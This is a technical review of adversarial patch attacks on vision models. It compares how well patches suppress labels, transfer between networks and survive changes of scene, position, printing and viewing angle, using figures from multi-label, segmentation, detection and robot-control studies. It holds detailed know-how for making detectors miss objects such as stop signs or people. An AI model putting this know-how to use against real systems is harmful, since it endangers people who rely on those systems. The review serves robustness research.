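In their 2025 work, Mahmood and Elhamifar mainly aimed to attack any combination of labels without a new optimisation for each. Forty labels have about a trillion combinations. They trained one perturbation per label, so that those needed could be added together. Because perturbations made separately interfere with one another, they trained each one with random amounts of the others mixed in, so that it would work in their presence, and required all of them to be perpendicular. The table gives the percentage of images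 in which every chosen label changed, for OpenImages and a classifier trained with ASL.

| Chosen labels | New optimisation for each combination | Sum of perturbations made separately | Sum of perturbations trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 97.9 | 29.6 | 95.8 |
| 5 | 95.7 | 0.4 | 95.2 |
| 20 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 95.2 |

Training them together has no advantage for suppressing one label and causes more collateral change. On MS-COCO, it raised the flip rate from 6.5% to 8.9% with ASL and from 7.4% to 9.7% with ML-Decoder.

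### From faint changes to a patch

The links between labels are part of the classifier, so they should affect a patch too. A consistency check should also work against a patch, because it examines only the classifier's output. It is unknown how often a patch would trigger the check. It is also unknown how much a patch would change the other labels, which Jiang and colleagues did not report for their stop-sign patches.

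The conflict between the gradients could depend on where the patch is placed. In the two-pixel example, if the patch covers only the first pixel, the gradients shrink to 2 for the chosen label and 1 for the others, and the projection leaves nothing. If the patch covers only the second pixel, they are 1 and 0, and there is no conflict. A real patch has thousands of pixel values, so neither extreme is likely, but the example suggests that a patch's position could affect its selectivity as well as its strength. An experimenter could test this by measuring the angle between the two gradients inside the patch at different positions.

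A patch can change each pixel far more than these attacks did, but it covers fewer pixels. If all pixels matter equally, changing 5% of the image by half the pixel range has half the first-order effect of changing every pixel by 5%. Linear estimates like this become unreliable for large changes. Projection also relies on a linear estimate, so each projected step slightly changes the loss on the other labels. The next step is designed to preserve that changed loss, not the original one, so errors could accumulate over the 100,000 steps that Labarbarie and colleagues used for their patches. A penalty that compares each logit with its value on the clean image would increase as the logits drifted.

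The penalty is also easier to apply to a universal patch, because it can be averaged over a batch. Projection would have to use the average gradient of the other labels, which protects them on average but allows damage in individual images. Protecting each label in each image soon becomes too demanding. With 80 classes and 100 images, there are 8,000 conditions, but a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has only 7,500 values. This count doesn't rule out a selective patch, because most absent labels are far from the threshold, so many of the conditions would be easy to meet.

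Making a patch stronger does not necessarily make it less selective. It can when other labels are unprotected, as in Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack on "bicycle", which also removed "person" above a pixel change of 0.125. With the penalty in place, however, raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.07 in the universal experiments on NUS-WIDE increased success from 63.5% to 99.7%, while the flip rate went from 5.3% to 5.1%. The two flip rates cover different sets of images because they include only successful attacks, but they don't suggest that extra strength weakens the protection.

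Two patches in different parts of an image change different pixels, so they automatically meet the requirement that the perturbations be perpendicular. They can still interfere with each other inside the network, where both act on the same features. The failure of separately made perturbations suggests that patches for "person" and "dog" might have to be trained together to suppress both labels in one scene.

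## How well does a patch work on models it was not made for?

A patch usually loses more than half of its effect when the victim differs from the source model, and sometimes nearly all of it. The main exceptions are when the victim is closely related to the source model and when the patch was optimised on several dissimilar models at once. In all the experiments below, the attacker never queries the victim, so success depends on what the models have in common.

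### Hiding a label from a second classifier

Only Jiang and colleagues appear to have measured how well a patch that hides a label from one multi-label classifier works on another. Their stop-sign patches succeeded about 90% of the time on the model they were made for, but only 33% to 41% of the time on the other, although both use ResNet-50 to extract features. A classifier built on another kind of network would probably be harder to fool.

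The relative drop, between a half and two thirds, is similar to the 43% and 61% drops for Labarbarie and colleagues' boundary-based patches when only the last layer of a single-label classifier changed. Much of the effect that fails to transfer may therefore be specific to the part of the network that turns features into labels. However, the stop-sign patches also had to behave differently when a trigger was in view, so a patch that only had to suppress a label might transfer better. It is also unclear how much of the 33% to 41% came from covering part of the sign, because there was no grey patch for comparison.

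None of these experiments tested a patch on a vision-language model. Such a model can list the objects in a picture, but it does so as text, without a decision threshold for each class, so the figures for multi-label classifiers may not apply to it.

"Transferability" has a second meaning in this field. *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021) uses it for the spread of an attack from one label to others within the same classifier, which is closer to collateral change than to transfer between models.

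### Ten kinds of patch on 24 networks

The broadest comparison of patches across models is the one by Labarbarie and colleagues, who worked with single-label ImageNet classifiers and measured the targeted success rate. They made patches by ten methods, each time optimising on one network and testing on the others. The 24 networks fall into six families:

- nine older convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, VGG19 and Inception v3
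- two copies of ResNet-50 trained by newer methods
- five EfficientNets, a newer convolutional design
- two ConvNeXts, which are more recent convolutional networks
- three DeiT networks, which are transformers and use attention to combine information from different parts of the image
- three Swin networks, which are also transformers

The nine destination classes were salamander, starfish, bird house, bullfrog, pinwheel, mongoose, brown bear, accordion and common iguana. The patches were 70 to 90 pixels wide, and the software pasted them at random places away from the main object in 10,000 test images. The table gives the mean targeted success rate, as a percentage, across the six victim families.

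| Source family | Log-probability (Brown) | Feature point | Distribution, exact | Distribution, sliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional | 10.22 | 4.37 | 11.90 | 7.60 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 6.26 | 1.74 | 7.77 | 7.17 |
| EfficientNet | 15.46 | 6.25 | 15.24 | 10.13 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.59 | 7.60 | 9.82 | 10.76 |
| DeiT | 3.37 | 13.60 | 16.32 | 15.01 |
| Swin | 2.12 | 9.30 | 21.14 | 22.56 |

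Distribution matching had the highest mean success rates, 22.56% and 21.14%, both with Swin as the source. The best decision-boundary patch, from EfficientNet, reached 15.46%, and the best feature-point patch, from DeiT, reached 13.60%. As a control, the researchers pasted in a photograph of a real object of the destination class. It succeeded in 1.39% of cases, so optimisation made a large difference to the best patches. But the decision-boundary patches from ConvNeXt did worse than the photograph, averaging 0.59%.

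None of the other six methods beat the log-probability loss's best result. One, which matches the output probabilities of patched images to those of the destination class, reached 13.77% with patches trained on EfficientNet. LaVAN, Karmon and colleagues' method, which also lowers the original class's score, reached 8.67%, and the remaining four stayed below 8%. LaVAN's result is little evidence about suppression, because the targeted success rate counts only predictions of the destination class.

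### How much depends on the source

The advantage of distribution matching depends heavily on the source model. For patches made on Swin, its mean was about ten times that of the log-probability loss. For patches made on EfficientNet, the exact version was slightly behind the log-probability loss, at 15.24% against 15.46%, and the sliced version was well behind. It is unclear why EfficientNet's results differ so much from those of the transformers.

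The averaging method also favours Swin, because each family counts equally in the means even though one has nine networks and another has two. If each of the 23 possible victims counted equally, the log-probability patches from EfficientNet would average about 22.6% and the sliced patches from Swin about 21.3%. This ranking gives a lot of weight to the older convolutional networks, which the EfficientNet patches fooled 37% of the time, compared with only 2% for ConvNeXt. The Swin patches succeeded at least 8.9% of the time on every family, so their advantage is that they work on many kinds of network, which matters when an attacker doesn't know which kind the victim is.

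The means also include models from the same family as the source model. The sliced version of the Swin patch fooled another Swin network 45% of the time, but its mean on the five unrelated families was 18.0%. Excluding the source model's family also lowers the mean to 15.6% for the exact version, 12.6% for the log-probability patches from EfficientNet and 9.8% for the feature-point patches from DeiT.

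The next table shows where the exact version transferred, in per cent. It includes a seventh family of two adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly classify training images that an attack has altered. Here, the attack made faint changes to the whole image rather than adding a patch.

| Source | Older conv. | ResNet-50, newer training | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | DeiT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
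|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older conv. | 39.7 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 19.0 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| EfficientNet | 35.1 | 10.5 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.5 | 12.2 | 0.9 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| DeiT | 22.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 39.5 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Swin | 20.6 | 17.9 | 8.1 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 49.1 | 0.7 |
| Adversarially trained | 39.8 | 10.7 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 19.9 | 5.3 | 39.0 |

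Transfer between two models depends on which one the patch was made on. Patches made on Swin fooled the older convolutional networks 21% of the time, but patches made on those networks fooled Swin only 3% of the time. Labarbarie and colleagues think the older networks are easier to fool because of their training, and results from the two retrained copies of ResNet-50 support this. The copies have the same architecture as one of the older networks, but patches made on the older networks fooled the copies only a third as often as they fooled the older networks themselves.

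Optimising one patch on up to four older convolutional networks together did not significantly raise its success on ConvNeXt or Swin.

Training the patches on adversarially trained networks did help. With these sources, the log-probability loss of Brown and colleagues produced a mean of 16.7% across the six ordinary families, slightly better than the 16.1% for exact distribution matching. None of those families contains a source model, so the fair comparison is with the Swin patches on unrelated networks, at 18.0% and 15.6%. A boundary loss can therefore transfer about as well as distribution matching if the attacker chooses a suitable source. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns that other networks ignore, so a patch has to use features that more networks share.

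### Losing the right class without gaining the chosen one

The best evidence on whether a patch can make an unfamiliar model lose the true class comes from attacks that failed at their own goal, which was to make the model report a chosen destination class. Labarbarie and colleagues tested patches made for ordinary networks on the two adversarially trained networks. Accuracy fell from 65.44% to 57.65%, but the networks reported the destination class in only 0.72% of images.

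Let C be the accuracy on clean images, R the accuracy with the patch and S the targeted success rate. The patch turned a correct prediction into a wrong one in at least C − R of the images, and the wrong prediction was the destination class in at most S of all images. In at least C − R − S of the images, the victim model therefore switched from the right class to one the attacker had not chosen. Here that is 65.44 − 57.65 − 0.72 = 7.07 percentage points, or about nine tenths of the drop in accuracy. So a patch can stop a model it was not made for from predicting the true class without making it predict the destination class.

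Some of this could be the effect of pasting any object into the picture, because the comparison includes no grey or noise patch for these two networks. The patches were also large. In a separate test, a patch 40 pixels wide in a corner lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by only 1.2 points, averaged over four methods, compared with 3.8 points for the older convolutional networks and 1.0 for Swin.

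The same pattern appears in a test with different patches and victims. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) optimised ten patches, each with its own destination class, jointly on three older convolutional networks. Each patch was 50 pixels wide and covered about 5% of the image, and they pasted each one into 5,000 test images. The table covers six of the victims not used in the optimisation. The last column gives the percentage-point fall in the share of images whose true class was among the ten highest-scoring classes. All other figures are percentages.

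| Victim | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patched | Destination class reported | Fall in top-ten accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 | 21.8 |
| Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s, mean | 60.0 | 45.5 | 0.4 | 11.7 |

MobileNet's accuracy fell by almost 20 points, although it predicted the destination class in fewer than 2% of images. MobileNet had no adversarial training, so the effect is not limited to adversarially trained networks.

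The last column helps show whether the true class left the top ten only because the destination class overtook it. The destination class can push only one other class out of the top ten. On the adversarially trained networks, it was in the top ten for about 4% of images, so it can account for at most about 4 of the 11.7 points. For the rest, either the true class's score fell or several other classes' scores rose. A classifier with thresholds would drop the label only if the true class's score fell, and a ranking does not show which of the two happened.

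Covering the object is a more serious problem in this experiment than in the previous one. Pintor and colleagues kept the middle of each patch within 68 pixels of the image's centre, horizontally and vertically, so many patches must have hidden part of the main object. They also tested randomly generated patches on a larger set of 127 networks and concluded that the optimised ones did more damage, but they present the comparison only in graphs. The 13 to 16 points that each adversarially trained network lost are therefore an upper estimate of what the optimised pattern contributed.

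These results also affect which network to choose. For systems that must withstand patches, Labarbarie and colleagues suggest either ConvNeXt or an adversarially trained network with a further defence. Adversarially trained networks do resist unfamiliar patches meant to make them report a chosen class, but their loss of 8 to 16 points of accuracy is less reassuring for an owner who mainly fears missed objects.

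### Street scenes, one pixel at a time

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, pole or person, to every pixel of an image. An attack on such a network resembles suppression when it lowers the true class's score without targeting a particular replacement. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) trained patches this way, to raise the cross-entropy of the true class, averaged over the pixels that the network still classified correctly.

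They made one patch for each of seven networks, six convolutional and one transformer (SegFormer). They pasted each patch into the centre of street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, where it covered 1.9% of the image. They scored the networks' predictions by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover. The results are then averaged over the classes, and a perfect score is 1.

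The patches lowered mIoU on the models they were made for by 0.035 to 0.385 compared with a patch of random noise. They had almost no effect on other networks, where the largest drop relative to the noise patch was 0.0023 across 42 source-victim pairs. Even the three PIDNets, which are different sizes of one design, were unaffected by one another's patches.

The accuracy losses on ImageNet should not be taken to show that it is generally easy to disturb the true class on an unfamiliar model, since these patches failed to do so. Possible reasons are that they were smaller relative to the image and that each was made using a single source model. The loss also excluded each pixel once the network misclassified it, much like a hinge loss with no margin, so many pixels may have ended up only just on the wrong side of the source model's decision boundary.

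On the convolutional networks, the patches mostly changed predictions near the patch, while on SegFormer the effect reached distant parts of the image. A multi-label classifier's outputs differ from these because each combines evidence from the whole image, so a local effect might change a label or might be too small to matter.

Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, obtained much better transfer by optimising a patch on two very different networks. They began with SegFormer alone and then added PIDNet-S, the smallest PIDNet. The difficulty with two sources is that a change to the patch that raises the loss on one may lower it on the other. They therefore added a term that rewards agreement between the two gradients:

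L_align = −cos(g_SegFormer, g_PIDNet-S)

Here g is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the patch's pixels. The term is −1 when the two networks' gradients point in the same direction and +1 when they point in opposite directions, and the optimiser minimises it along with the rest of the loss. Removing the term raised the mIoU on the four unseen victim models by 0.02 to 0.03, so it accounts for a modest part of the effect.

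Most of the other improvements concern where the patch goes. The software found the class for which SegFormer's predictions were least certain, "pole", and placed the patch on or near poles in the image. The table gives the mIoU of the four victim models, so lower figures mean a more effective patch. The second column gives results for the patch that Shekhar and colleagues made on PIDNet-S.

| Victim | Random noise | 2025 patch, centre | OmniPatch, centre | OmniPatch, near poles |
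|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.753 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.669 | 0.641 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.604 |

In the headline result, the mIoU fell 10% to 17% from its clean value, but that result compares patches in different places. With both patches in the centre, the newer one lowered the mIoU by about 0.04 more than noise did on every victim model, while the older one did almost no better than noise. This difference is the best evidence that using two dissimilar sources helps. On the two PIDNets, moving the patch to the poles lowered the mIoU more than the improved transfer did.

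Noise near the poles might have done some of the same damage, because a patch there can hide thin objects that count as much in the mIoU as the road does. Aggarwal and colleagues normally placed patches near the poles, but on three of the four victim models their noise scores are within 0.0001 of the 2025 scores, which were measured with noise in the centre. They may therefore have placed their noise in the centre too, in which case the comparison does not control for position.

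Improving transfer seems to have made the patch somewhat weaker on the source models. With the patch in the centre, PIDNet-S scored 0.829 under the newer patch and 0.779 under the one made for PIDNet-S alone. A patch that has to work on two networks can make less use of the peculiarities of either.

### Whole-image attacks on scenes with several objects

Two earlier attacks were tested directly for transfer between multi-label classifiers, but they spread faint changes over the whole image. Each uses a generator, a second network trained to produce a separate perturbation for every image.

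In *GAMA*, Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022) trained their generators using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared set of features. The generator moves an image's features away from those of the original and towards those of an unrelated caption, such as "a photo depicts car and bicycle" for a picture of a sofa and a bottle. It could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels. On clean PASCAL VOC images, the six victim models had an average Hamming score, which measures how well the reported labels match the true ones, of 82.7%.

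When VGG19 was the source model, the attack reduced the score to 5.9% on VGG19 and 6.1% on the closely related VGG16, but only to between 41% and 53% on four ResNet and DenseNet classifiers. When ResNet-152 was the source, the score was 20.5% on that network and 32% to 50% on the other five. The attack's success on multi-label classifiers thus depends on model family, as Labarbarie and colleagues found for patches, though a drop of 30 points or more on an unrelated network is still considerable.

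A second attack gave very different results. *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to change every label in the image. (The title's "patches" are small regions of the network's features, not objects pasted into the scene.) Its generator makes the features at each position less like the original ones there and more like those from elsewhere in the same image. On PASCAL VOC, the attack lowered mean accuracy from about 83% on clean images to 52.7% when the victim was the source model and 54.4% when it was a different model.

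The difference of 1.7 points mainly reflects a weak result on the source models rather than almost perfect transfer. The choice of source hardly mattered. VGG19 scored 43% to 46% whichever of the three networks the generator had trained on, and DenseNet-169 scored 58% to 60%. The perturbations may have acted as a general disturbance that affects some networks more than others. A transfer result therefore needs the absolute success rate on both models as well as the ratio between them.

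Neither attack was designed to remove one label and keep the rest, and their scores don't distinguish missing labels from false ones. In its usual form, the Hamming score for an image is the number of labels that appear in both the true and the reported list, divided by the number that appear in either. For a photograph of a person and a dog, the output "dog" scores 1/2 because it misses the person, and "person, dog, car, sheep" also scores 1/2 because it adds two false labels.

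## Does one patch work across scenes, positions and prints?

Even on its source model, a patch has to work in images other than those the attacker used to optimise it. It usually works well on similar photographs, but moving it to another corner of the image or viewing it from a steep angle can remove nearly all of its effect. No study described here has tested a suppression patch for a multi-label classifier on unfamiliar scenes, so most of the evidence comes from single-label classifiers, detectors and robots.

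### Evidence of varying strength

Suppose a patch lowers the "keyboard" logit by 3 in every picture, and the classifier reports a label when its probability exceeds 0.5. A keyboard alone on a carpet has a logit of 2, or a probability of 0.88. The patch reduces the logit to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the label disappears. A keyboard on a desk, next to a monitor and a mouse, has a logit of 5, or a probability of 0.99. The patch reduces the logit to 2 and the probability to 0.88, so the classifier still reports a keyboard. The second label is much harder to remove, although the two probabilities differ by only 0.11 without the patch.

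The desk scene has a higher logit because the monitor and mouse support the label, much as snow supports "snowboard". A larger object, or several of the same kind, would also tend to raise the logit.

The suppression rate therefore depends on the test scenes even when the patch lowers the logit by the same amount in every image. If the clean logits are spread evenly between 0 and 6, this patch suppresses the label in half of the images, but if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, it does so in only a sixth.

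Context can also help the attacker. Suppose half of the patch's effect in desk scenes comes from disrupting the monitor's features. On the carpet there is no monitor, so the logit falls by only 1.5, from 2 to 0.5, and the classifier still outputs the keyboard label. A patch optimised mainly on desk scenes could therefore fail on the carpet, even though the classifier has less evidence for the keyboard there.

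A patch that adds a label depends less on the scene than one that suppresses a label, because it supplies the evidence for its label itself. Brown and colleagues called their patch scene-independent because the attacker doesn't need to know the lighting, the camera angle or what else is in view. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) attributes this partly to the single-label setting, where one high-confidence "toaster" prediction can override every other class.

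In a multi-label classifier, adding a label may still be easier than suppressing one if a single convincing region is enough for the classifier to report the label. A patch that adds a label then has to create only one such region, while a suppression patch has to counter every region that supports the label. This advantage should be smaller in a classifier that averages its features over the whole image. The starting logit of an absent class also varies, so the difference is one of degree, and no experiment described here measures it.

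### New images from the same collection

A patch optimised over many images works best on new images of the same kind. Labarbarie and colleagues used each training photograph about 125 times when optimising a patch, with a new patch position and rotation each time. A colour patch of 90 by 90 pixels has only 24,300 values, too few to store a separate solution for every picture, so it has to use patterns that work in many of them.

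The average over the training images can hide a group on which the patch always fails, such as photographs with very high logits. A success rate on held-out images also depends on the mix of easy and hard scenes in that collection. Images held out from the classifier's training may still have been used to optimize the patch. Jiang and colleagues tested their stop-sign patches on 100 MS-COCO images that were not used to train the classifier, but this does not establish that the images were also excluded when the patches were optimized.

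If a patch changed the features by the same amount in every image, it would also lower the logit by the same amount, at least in the simplest classifier design. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a patch caused a nearly constant change in the visual encoder of a world action model, a robot controller that learns how the scene will develop as the robot acts. They optimised the patch on six frames from one simulated task to change the encoder's output as much as possible. The patch covered about 6.5% of the input and reduced the robot's success rate across 40 simulated tasks from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch of the same size left it at 81.45%.

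Outside the area of the patch, the average change in the encoder's output over 12 views of the original task closely matched the direction of the change in 36 other views. The median cosine similarity was 0.981, where 1 means exactly the same direction, compared with 0.716 for a random patch. The encoder's outputs for unpatched views of different tasks had a similarity of only 0.371, so the patch's effect varied much less between scenes than the unpatched outputs did.

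An attention layer helps explain why one patch can work across different views. The patch's pixels are the same in every view, so the layer receives much the same signal from them each time and spreads it across the image. Measured by squared size, less than 1% of the change the patch caused lay outside the patch's area before this layer, and about 71% did after it.

Similar shifts can lower one logit by different amounts. A cosine of 0.981 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. Suppose the average shift has length 10, the label's weights have length 1, and the shift lowers the logit by 3. Another shift of the same length, 11 degrees away, could lower it by 1.1 to 4.8. With hundreds of features, a deviation in a random direction would barely change the drop, but deviations that depend on the objects in the scene might not be random. The patch also stayed in one corner of one simulator's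 images, and its objective rewarded any large change rather than the loss of a particular label.

### New backgrounds and other objects

Training can prepare a patch only for combinations of objects that appear in the training images. Held-out images from the same collection usually lack the same combinations as the training images, so testing on them does not reveal this weakness.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a more direct test of the effect of backgrounds, using person detectors. The researchers covered the clothes of computer-generated people with a mosaic of coloured cells. They kept the colours fixed and used the detector YOLOv10b to optimise the positions of the points that define the cells. They then cut the people out of their original scenes and pasted them onto photographs of other places. The control was a random mosaic in the same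 colours. The table gives average precision for "person", averaged over several thresholds for how closely the predicted box must match the true one.

| Colours | Original background: control | Original background: optimised | New background: control | New background: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Spring | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Coastal | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Sahara | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
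| Urban 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Night 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Whether the effect grew or shrank depends on the measure. The optimised patterns lowered average precision by 0.32 to 0.43 on the original backgrounds and by 0.35 to 0.51 on the new ones. But the detector also found the people much more easily on the new backgrounds, probably because cutting them out left a visible border around them. On the new backgrounds, the detector kept a larger share of the control's average precision for four of the five sets of colours, and about the same share for Urban 1. With the Sahara colours, the share rose from 43% to 59%.

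This fits the keyboard example, in which stronger evidence leaves more for the patch to cancel, but the comparison is loose because average precision is not a logit. The patterns also covered most of each person's clothing, and the test was entirely digital. By contrast, a patch optimised on one photograph collection and pasted onto people in MS-COCO images lowered average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 relative to the control. The small drop could be due to the change of collection or to a weak patch.

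An attacker could prepare for difficult scenes by sampling them more often during training. *MEC-Patch* (2026) applies this idea to detectors that combine visible and infrared images, in simulated snowfields, deserts and cities at night. It reports success rates of 53.5% to 59.0% as evidence of stability across scenes. However, that range compares different detectors, so it does not show how much success varied with the terrain. The squared hinge loss would have a related effect in a multi-label classifier. Neither method helps when a scene's evidence for the target class is too strong for any patch of the permitted size to suppress.

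Jiang and colleagues' stop-sign patches provide the clearest evidence that other objects matter to a multi-label classifier. In most tests, the presence of a traffic cone elsewhere in the picture determined whether the classifier reported the sign. They conclude that the attack depends strongly on background and context. They had trained the patches to respond to the cone, so an ordinary suppression patch may be less sensitive to nearby objects. But ordinary training does not rule this sensitivity out, particularly for objects that are rare in the training images.

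Jiang and colleagues also offer a proof that context can influence the prediction for an object in any nonlinear network. This is too broad, since a nonlinear function can treat each pixel separately, as a sum of squares does. Their experiments are better evidence. In one, with a real sign, a real cone and the detector YOLOv5, the patch hid the sign in 95.5% of frames when the cone was close by and in 51.5% when the cone was further away. They suggest that the rate fell because they had trained with too few cone positions and because each part of the network responds to only a limited area of the image. They had optimised the patch on photographs of the place where they tested it, so the experiment did not test it against a new background.

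Comparing suppression rates between groups of images could reveal whether a patch accidentally depends on scene context. If a patch hides "keyboard" in 70% of images with a monitor and 30% of those without one, context has a large effect that the overall rate doesn't show. The two groups should have similar "keyboard" logits without the patch, because otherwise the difference could reflect how strong the evidence for a keyboard was to begin with.

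### Moving and resizing the patch

A patch optimised for one position can fail almost completely elsewhere. Lu and colleagues moved their patch from the upper left corner of the camera view to each of the other three corners. The robot then completed 93.5% to 95.0% of its tasks, about as many as with a random patch in the same places. When they optimised a new patch for each corner, the robot completed none of its tasks. The other corners were therefore just as vulnerable, but the original patch had not been trained there.

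Karmon and colleagues had reduced this sensitivity by drawing random positions during training. Labarbarie and colleagues also trained this way, so their position study tests how much sensitivity remains. They pasted patches 40 pixels wide, about 3% of the image, at nine fixed positions, grouped into the corners, the centre, and a "cross" that presumably consists of the places in between. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from its value on clean images, averaged over four ways of making the patch.

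| Victim networks | Corners | Cross | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional | 3.8 | 7.3 | 13.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| EfficientNet | 1.3 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| DeiT | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Swin | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarially trained | 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.4 |

The patches were meant to make the networks predict a particular class, but the fall in accuracy is a closer measure of suppression than the targeted success rate. The centre was the most damaging position for every family. This must be partly because a patch there often covers the object. Labarbarie and colleagues argue that the patch is too small for covering to explain the whole effect, and the modest losses of ConvNeXt and Swin support this. But those networks may cope better with partly hidden objects, and the study did not include a grey or noise patch to test that explanation.

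The corner figures are more relevant to a suppression patch placed away from the object, and they are low. Training with random positions lets one patch work in many places, but not equally well in all of them. It also makes the patch somewhat weaker than one trained for a single fixed position, because a fixed-position patch can exploit details of how the network processes that part of the image.

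A small increase in patch size can make an attack much more effective. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a robot completed 65.6% of its tasks with a patch covering 3.35% of the input, but only 3.85% with a patch covering 3.96%. With random patches of the same sizes, it completed 90.8% and 89.25%, so the extra covered area cannot explain the drop. A label with a decision threshold could disappear just as suddenly, because the output changes only when the logit crosses zero. Testing a single size may therefore be misleading about how dangerous a patch is.

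### From printer to camera

A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and a camera adds blur, noise, shadows and perspective. An attacker can simulate some of these effects during training, as with changes of position. Labarbarie and colleagues varied the patch's brightness and blur, added noise, scaled it to between 70 and 110 pixels, and rotated it by up to 10 degrees in the plane of the image and 5 degrees about the other two axes.

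They first printed patches made on Swin, with "bird house" as the destination class, scanned them and pasted the scans into digital test images. This measures the effect of printing and scanning but leaves out the camera and lighting of a real scene. They then filmed a banana, a cup and a keyboard while moving a printed patch around each object. The table gives targeted success rates on networks other than the source model.

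| Patch objective | Digital | Printed and scanned | Filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching, exact | 20.04% | 12.59% | 29.3% |
| Distribution matching, sliced | 19% | 12.41% | 23.4% |
| Feature point | 8.65% | 4.54% | 9.3% |
| LaVAN | 1.53% | 1.05% | Under 2% |
| Log-probability (Brown) | 1.3% | 1.1% | Under 2% |

Printing and scanning reduced the success of the distribution-matching patches by a little over a third and that of the feature-point patch by nearly half. The two decision-boundary patches hardly worked on other networks even in digital form, so printing and scanning could not reduce their success much.

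The higher rates in the last column probably reflect an easier test, since filming can't have improved the patches. The filmed test used three objects at close range instead of 10,000 varied photographs. The rates also seem to have differed a good deal between objects. In a separate analysis of a patch next to the cup, the exact method reached only 14.8% under good conditions. If the same footage made up a third of the data behind the 29.3% average, the banana and the keyboard must have averaged about 37%.

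When Labarbarie and colleagues rotated the printed patches by 45 degrees, far beyond the 10 degrees used in training, the exact method's success rate next to the cup fell from 14.8% to about 7%, and the feature-point patch's fell from 5.7% to below 1%. Dim light had less effect, lowering the exact method's rate to 12.6%. All these tests measured how often the classifier answered "bird house", not how often it stopped reporting "cup" or "keyboard".

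Colour errors in printing could also weaken a patch. In the camouflage experiments, recolouring the optimised pattern with a different set of colours removed most of its effect. This suggests that the shapes alone are not enough, although a printer would not change the colours so drastically.

Lu and colleagues also report that their patch cut a real robot arm's success at putting a banana in a bowl from 92% to zero under one controller and from 80% to 20% under another, in 50 trials each. However, the paper's ethics statement describes all the experiments as simulations in which the researchers altered the model's input images, so it is unclear whether a printed patch was ever in front of the camera.

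A camera's viewpoint is hard to imitate with flat images. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene from different positions. They had optimised each patch towards a destination class from a single view, using the usual random transformations and the same classifier that they used for testing. For comparison, they predicted the success rate by distorting a flat image of the patch to fit each view and pasting it in. The table gives the viewing angle, which is larger for more oblique views.

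| Distance | Angle | Success in real photographs | Success predicted by pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% |
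| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% |

The overall prediction was only 6 points too high, but it was 60 points too high for close, oblique views, where the real patches almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch keeps too much of its front-facing appearance, which a real patch loses when viewed from the side. An attacker who trains with pasted patches faces the same problem, because the training images do not show how the patch will look on camera. The high success at 1 to 3 metres and over 45 degrees doesn't fit a simple decline with angle. The seven scenes may have contributed unequally to the rows.

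In a larger set of reconstructed scenes, patches that worked from the original view often failed outside a narrow range of viewpoints. Training with transformations that respect the geometry of the scene widened this range. Penalties for rough patterns and unprintable colours mainly affected how smooth and printable the patch was.

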